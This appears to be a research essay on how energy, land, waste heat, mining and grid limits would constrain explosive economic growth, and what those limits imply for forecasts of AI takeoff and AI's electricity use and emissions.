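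Land matters more. Hein and Rudelle cite estimates that wind, solar, hydropower and biomass could supply between 200,000 and 1 million TWh a year, or 23 to 114 TW, after allowing for other uses of land. Solar panels on about 2% of the land could supply 114 TW, which is less than a fiftieth of Binder's 6,000 TW. In Hein and Rudelle's scenarios without fusion or space-based solar power, the economy could grow to between 1.3 and 14 times its 2017 size. At 30% annual growth, it would reach even the higher limit in about ten years.

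The gap between 114 and 6,000 TW comes mostly from decisions about how much land to keep for farms, forests, homes and wildlife. Halloy and colleagues distinguish hard limits set by physics, soft limits set by practical difficulties, and environmental limits, beyond which damage makes the planet less habitable. A government that wanted to keep its forests would reach the environmental limit first. Competition between countries would push them to use more land, and deserts have a lot of it. An area the size of the Sahara, about 9 million square kilometres, would supply 360 TW, 18 times present energy use.

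### Must output stop growing when energy does?

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in 1971 that the economy turns concentrated energy and materials, which have low entropy, into waste heat and scattered matter, which have high entropy. This process cannot reverse by itself. *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* explains that he thought sunlight could hold off this rise in entropy for a time, but that the limited supply of sunlight also limits the economy. His student Herman Daly concluded that economies should aim for a steady physical size.

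Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, who both later won the Nobel prize in economics, reached more optimistic results in 1974. Solow used a Cobb-Douglas function with a finite stock of a resource such as oil. He showed that people could keep consumption constant forever, even without new technology, if the exponent on capital was larger than the exponent on the resource. Each year they would use less oil and make up for it with more machines. Stiglitz added technological progress and population growth, and found that consumption per person need not fall if

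rate of technological progress ≥ resource's share of income × rate of population growth

With a resource share of 5% and population growth of 1% a year, progress of just 0.05% a year would be enough.

Daly objected that this was like baking an ever larger cake from the same flour by hiring more cooks. Machines and workers transform materials, so they cannot entirely replace those materials. Kümmel (2024) likewise argues in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* that mainstream economists ignored the laws of thermodynamics when they attacked the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* argues that the usual assumption, that doubling all inputs doubles output, leaves out the friction that makes every real production process irreversible.

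Solow accepted that growth would have to end if there were a limit on output per unit of a resource. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the elasticity of substitution is below 1, which would put a ceiling on output. Thermodynamics alone does not settle this, because it sets a minimum energy for making a tonne of steel but not for making a dollar of output.

Georgescu-Roegen's argument is weaker for materials than for energy. He held that matter also becomes irrecoverably scattered, but the atoms remain on Earth, and people with enough energy can collect them again, as they do when they extract iodine from seawater. Many mineral shortages would therefore increase the demand for energy, which makes the energy limit more important.

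Abbot and Malani make the optimistic case with modern data, though for ordinary rates of growth. They calculate that output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020, so total output could grow that fast without using more energy. They also model how long growth could continue before waste heat stopped it. The result depends heavily on how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When the parameter that measures this is 2.5, the median estimate across the industries in one study, growth stops in less than a century. At 1.1 it stops in under 200 years, at 1.0 it stops in more than a thousand, and at 0.9 waste heat never stops it.

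None of these results supports 30% growth on a fixed energy supply. Output per unit of energy would have to rise 25 times as fast as in Abbot and Malani's record, and efficiency gains could not sustain that for long. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their electricity into motion, and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Even if Solow and Stiglitz are right that living standards can keep rising on limited resources, explosive growth would end within a few years after the physical expansion sustaining it stopped.

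### Industry in space

Using energy in space would give the economy far more sunlight and ease the limit set by waste heat. Hein and Rudelle point out that satellites beaming solar power to Earth would get round the shortage of land but not the waste-heat limit, because people would still use the energy on the ground. Factories and computers in orbit would instead release their heat into space, and people on Earth could buy the products.

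Data centres are better suited to space than steelworks, because they can send their product down as a signal. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, who mention free cooling as one attraction. But in a vacuum, a data centre can only lose heat by radiation. An ideal flat radiator at room temperature emits about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a data centre using one gigawatt would need more than a square kilometre of radiator.

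Growth would also have to move into space extremely quickly. Hein and Rudelle calculate that if the Earth's economy stopped growing but the total economy still grew by 1% a year, the space economy would overtake the Earth's within about 70 years. At 30% growth, this would take less than three years. The rockets, orbital factories and mines needed to support the space economy would have to exist well before the Earth's limits took effect, and they would have their own construction delays and payback times.

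If energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in 117 years. People would then have to collect energy from other stars, and Nachtrieb and Smith show that the speed of light would limit further growth. If stars are spread evenly, the energy available grows with the cube of the distance people have reached, so that distance must grow at a third of the rate of energy use. At 30% a year, the frontier would have to move faster than light once it was about 11 light years away.

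## How do physical constraints change forecasts of AI takeoff?

An economy growing 30% a year would reach the Earth's limits within one to three decades. Many AI forecasters expect AI to surpass people much sooner. They call the transition from AI that matches human abilities to AI that far exceeds them "takeoff". The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, tracks takeoff through milestones such as AI that can do all coding and AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all mental work (superintelligence).

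A takeoff forecast can be about how fast AI research speeds up, how fast robots and factories multiply, or how fast GDP grows. These need not happen together. Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity, and AI uses only part of that, so AI research could go ten times as fast while the world economy still grew by 3%. An energy shortage could therefore hold back industry and GDP for years while barely slowing AI research.

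### Why software can run ahead of power stations

AI improves when researchers find better algorithms, engineers design better chips and factories make more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats each of these as a possible feedback loop. Making more chips takes factories and electricity, but a better algorithm can run on existing chips. A data centre draws roughly the same power whichever program it runs, so an algorithm that needs half as much computing doubles what the data centre can do without using more power.

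*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company that bought no new chips could train models as if its stock of chips had tripled every year.

The existing stock of AI processors is also large. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2025, roughly New York State's peak demand, and their main processors account for about 40% of that. A common type of AI processor draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed that Erdil and Besiroglu assume for the brain. On that assumption, the processors already running could do the thinking of about 17 million people. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower, but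 even 1.7 million is many times the number of people who do AI research now.

Researchers also have to run experiments, which use chips and electricity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with the CES function that showed how a fixed energy supply limits output. Computing takes the place of energy as the scarce input, with a starting weight of one half instead of 5%. The ceiling formula then puts the fastest that research could go, compared with today, at

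2^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research work and computing. At about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American factories, the maximum is six times today's speed, however many AI researchers there are. At 0.83 it is 32 times, and at 0.91 it is about 1,000 times.

Forethought's note argues that factory estimates are too low for AI research because they come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Better algorithms also allow more experiments by reducing the computing each one needs. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and better algorithms don't allow more of those. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number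 of such experiments has fallen for ten years without slowing progress. But total computing grew enormously over those years, so nobody has yet seen what happens to progress when total computing stays fixed.

The note gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power in under a year. By contrast, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), predicts that AI able to do human work will probably arrive between 2028 and 2032 but will learn too slowly to invent radically better algorithms soon, so AI progress will depend on how fast chips and data centres are built. If that is right, limits on energy supply could delay the development of AI as well as its use.

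### What the forecasts assume about chips and power

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026, mainly because METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself probably causes about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that 2027 will bring AI that a company would choose over the best human research team, unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

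Most of their methods extend recent trends, such as the pace of research, the speed-up that employees report and the share of research tasks that AI performs. These trends occurred while companies' supply of chips and electricity was growing quickly, so extending them assumes that this growth continues. That is a fairly safe assumption for 2027, since companies have already ordered many of the chips and started constructing the buildings.

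It is much less safe for the 2030s. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If chips' energy efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the new chips' demand for electricity nearly doubles annually. At that pace, AI data centres starting from 30 GW would, within about seven years, need as much electricity as the whole world uses now.

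Researchers disagree about how soon power will become a problem. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest single training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, or between an eighth and a half of the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that one company could gather only 10% to 40% of the available power or chips for a single run. In December 2025, Epoch AI researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

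*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) extends a forecast in which American AI capacity grows from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another five years at that pace would take it to 500 GW, which would use more electricity than all American customers now buy. The 2025 figure looks too low, because the world had 30 GW of AI capacity by the end of that year and the United States had far more than a sixth of it. With a higher starting figure and the same growth rate, the power shortage would come sooner.

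The immediate problem is delivering electricity. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that America generates enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Goldman Sachs also sees the grid as the main obstacle, according to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026).

AI companies can get around much of this by spending more. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reports that electricity made up only about 1.6% of costs for the largest AI companies in 2023, and 13% to 15% for firms that only run data centres. A company in the first group could pay several times the usual price for electricity, or buy its own gas turbines, without changing its plans much, whereas an aluminium smelter could not. In a shortage, AI companies would therefore tend to get the electricity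 they need while other industries went without.

### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* divides the physical part of takeoff into stages. At first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through phone cameras and telling each person what to do next. Then robots replace the workers. Finally, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

The estimate that the human stage will raise physical output about tenfold comes from multiplying three rough gains: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move to manual jobs. All three concern labour. A bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks, and firing them takes energy. Unless the supply of energy and materials also grew tenfold, the gain would be smaller. In the earlier CES example, output rose only 6.9-fold when workers and machines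 both increased tenfold but the energy supply stayed fixed.

For the robot stage, one estimate starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment. That implies doubling in about two years, or one year or less if factories run day and night under better management. Another estimate starts from a robot that costs about $100,000 and could earn about $240,000 a year if it worked around the clock at twice the average speed. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but including new factories for the robots brings the estimate back to about a year. Both estimates use today's prices, so they assume that energy and materials stay as cheap as they are now.

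The calculation of later growth ignores resource limits for simplicity, except for a final ceiling of 100 trillion robots, which assumes that robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 100 watts each. Their total power use would be 10,000 terawatts (TW), more than Binder's figure of 6,000 TW for solar panels on all the Earth's land. This also leaves no power for smelters, vehicles or homes, and robots are only 1.4% of output in Binder's growing economy. A ceiling a hundred times lower would remove about seven of the thirty doublings between today's robot population and 100 trillion. Robots could still become much quicker to build before then if their cost fell with experience as fast as costs have in other industries.

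In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. That fits the growth models, in which industry has constant returns but new ideas get harder to find. So energy and materials would constrain the industrial feedback loop, which is slower than the software loop but may be more reliable.

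### Models that add energy to AI growth

Economists who model AI's electricity use mostly expect modest economic gains. Bogmans and colleagues simulate 25 regions and 36 industries, raising productivity in the computing sector until its electricity use matches industry forecasts. In those forecasts, data-centre demand grows to 2030 by 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. In the simulation, world GDP grows half a percentage point a year faster than it would without AI.

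They then make energy harder to supply. If power companies can expand freely, American electricity prices in 2030 are only 0.9% higher than without the AI boom. If solar and wind power grow no faster than in the previous five years, and grid investment does not rise to meet AI's demand, prices are 8.6% higher. The limit on grid investment matters more than the limit on renewables. Electricity then moves from other users to AI, which reduces growth in energy-intensive manufacturing by 0.3 percentage points a year and American GDP growth by 0.1 points.

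This modelling is useful for seeing who loses when power is short, but not for judging whether a shortage could stop AI. The modellers chose the size of the AI boom to fit a forecast of its electricity use, so AI's growth is an assumption in every scenario. An economy in which AI adds half a percentage point to growth also puts far less strain on the grid than one growing by 30%.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to a long-term model of energy and climate. Without efficiency gains, American AI data centres would use about 420 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, or roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Changing how strongly demand responds to price alters electricity use by no more than 5%, but the response to income matters much more. The default assumption is that a 1% rise in income increases demand for computing by 2.5%.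 Raising that to 3.5% increases electricity use by about 150% by mid-century.

Kim and colleagues do not consider explosive growth, but their assumptions imply that it would raise AI's electricity use even in their most optimistic scenario, in which computers become about 34% more efficient each year until 2035. In that scenario, if incomes grow by 2% a year, demand for computing grows by about 5% a year and AI's electricity use falls. If incomes grow by 30% a year, demand nearly doubles every year and electricity use rises by about 43% a year.

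In Haver Analytics' *The Age of Constraints, Part 2, AI and the Energy Reality Check* (2025), the economist Andy Cates argues that little can replace energy, and that costly power could keep productivity growth weak despite AI. Cates supports this with a chart of energy prices and use since the early 2000s, not a model. China's industrial boom during that period would have raised energy prices and use anyway.

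### The energy transition under faster growth

Climate and energy scenarios assume growth close to the historical rate. Climate researchers rely on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how population, income and technology might develop. In the fastest-growing pathway, world output rises by about 3% a year on average over the century. The IEA's main scenarios assume annual growth of a little under 3%.

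*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, income per person is growing by 1.8% a year in 2100. Growth is 2.1% if AI matters about as much as earlier information technology, and 4.1% if it amounts to a new industrial revolution. Even 4.1% is about a seventh of the explosive rate. With weak climate policy, the industrial revolution case raises emissions in 2100 from 62 billion to 111 billion tonnes of CO2 and warming by 0.8°C, to 4.2°C. Energy is not a separate input in the model, so the model cannot represent energy shortages.

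The table shows ten years of faster growth. It starts from annual energy use of 633 exajoules, the figure Nachtrieb and Smith use, and annual emissions of about 38 billion tonnes of CO2. It assumes that the energy-output elasticity is 0.7, from the comparison of countries, and that CO2 per unit of energy falls by 0.9% a year, as it did in 2025. The last column assumes fossil fuels now supply four-fifths of energy.

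| Annual growth of output | Energy use after ten years (exajoules) | CO2 emissions after ten years (billion tonnes a year) | Years until total emissions reach a trillion tonnes | First-year growth in clean energy needed to stop fossil fuel use rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 780 | 43 | 23 | 10% |
| 10% | 1,230 | 68 | 16 | 35% |
| 30% | 4,000 | 220 | 10 | 100% |

A trillion tonnes corresponds to the 2°C limit discussed earlier. At 10% growth, total clean energy would have to expand about as fast as solar power has recently. At 30%, clean energy would have to double in the first year.

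By contrast, Nicholas Stern and Mattia Romani argued in 2025 that AI could speed up the move to clean energy. They estimated that AI's own energy demand would emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035, as Bogmans and colleagues report. That is 1% to 4% of today's energy emissions, so AI could more than offset it by cutting emissions elsewhere by a few per cent. Better forecasts of wind and sunshine, less waste in buildings and quicker battery research could plausibly achieve this if the economy grows at its usual pace.

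Cancelling AI's emissions is much harder if AI also makes the economy grow quickly. Ye and colleagues calculate that if AI resembles earlier information technology, it would have to cut CO2 per dollar of output by about 28% to cancel the emissions it causes under weak climate policy. If it brings a new industrial revolution, the required cut is about 90%. Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took 26 years to achieve a cut comparable to the larger one.

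MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and least where they depend on slow or expensive experiments. For example, AI could propose thousands of new solar materials in a week, but finding out whether one survives years of sun and rain takes longer.

One advantage of fast growth for the climate is that most equipment would be new. If energy use grew 6.3-fold in ten years and every new source were clean, fossil fuels' share would fall from 80% to 13% without any plants closing, though emissions would not fall. But an economy trying to grow quickly has a reason to use fossil fuels first, because Binder estimates that it could grow considerably faster on them than on today's solar power.

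Limiting emissions need not reduce investment in AI. In the transformative case, Ye and colleagues find that a 2°C limit raises optimal AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% to 12.7% of output, because climate damage would otherwise reduce the returns on AI. The finding depends on the economy getting as much clean energy as it needs, which would be doubtful at 30% growth.

### When each constraint would bind

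Software progress could take AI past human level before any of the constraints below has much effect on that progress, except for grid connections for new data centres. The constraints mainly affect industry and GDP. The table gives years after energy use begins to grow by 30% a year, except where it gives building times.

| Constraint | When it would bind | Slows or stops growth? | Strength of the evidence |
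|---|---|---|---|
| Energy hardware | At once. In Binder's main scenario, energy supply takes about four years to double the first time | Slows | Strong for today's equipment, weak for untested designs |
| Grid connections | Already, for American data centres. New lines often take 5 to 15 years | Slows. Factories next to power stations avoid some of the wait | Strong for today, weak for an automated economy, because much of the delay is planning and permits |
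| Mines | Within the first few doublings. In Binder's solar design, copper reserves run out after about 15 years | Slows. Aluminium can replace most copper wiring | Fair for the size of deposits, weak for how fast new mines could open |
| Factories | At once. Most take one to two years to build | Slows | Fair. Industry data and robot costs give similar speeds, but both assume full automation |
| Land | After 7 years if solar panels may cover 2% of land, 13 years for a tenth and 22 years for all of it | Stops growth of solar power on Earth. Nuclear power or industry in space could continue it | Strong for the arithmetic, but how much land to use is a political choice |
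| Waste heat | After about 18 years with nuclear or fossil energy, when warming from heat alone would reach about 3°C | Stops growth of energy use on Earth | Strong for the physics, fair for the exact amount of warming |
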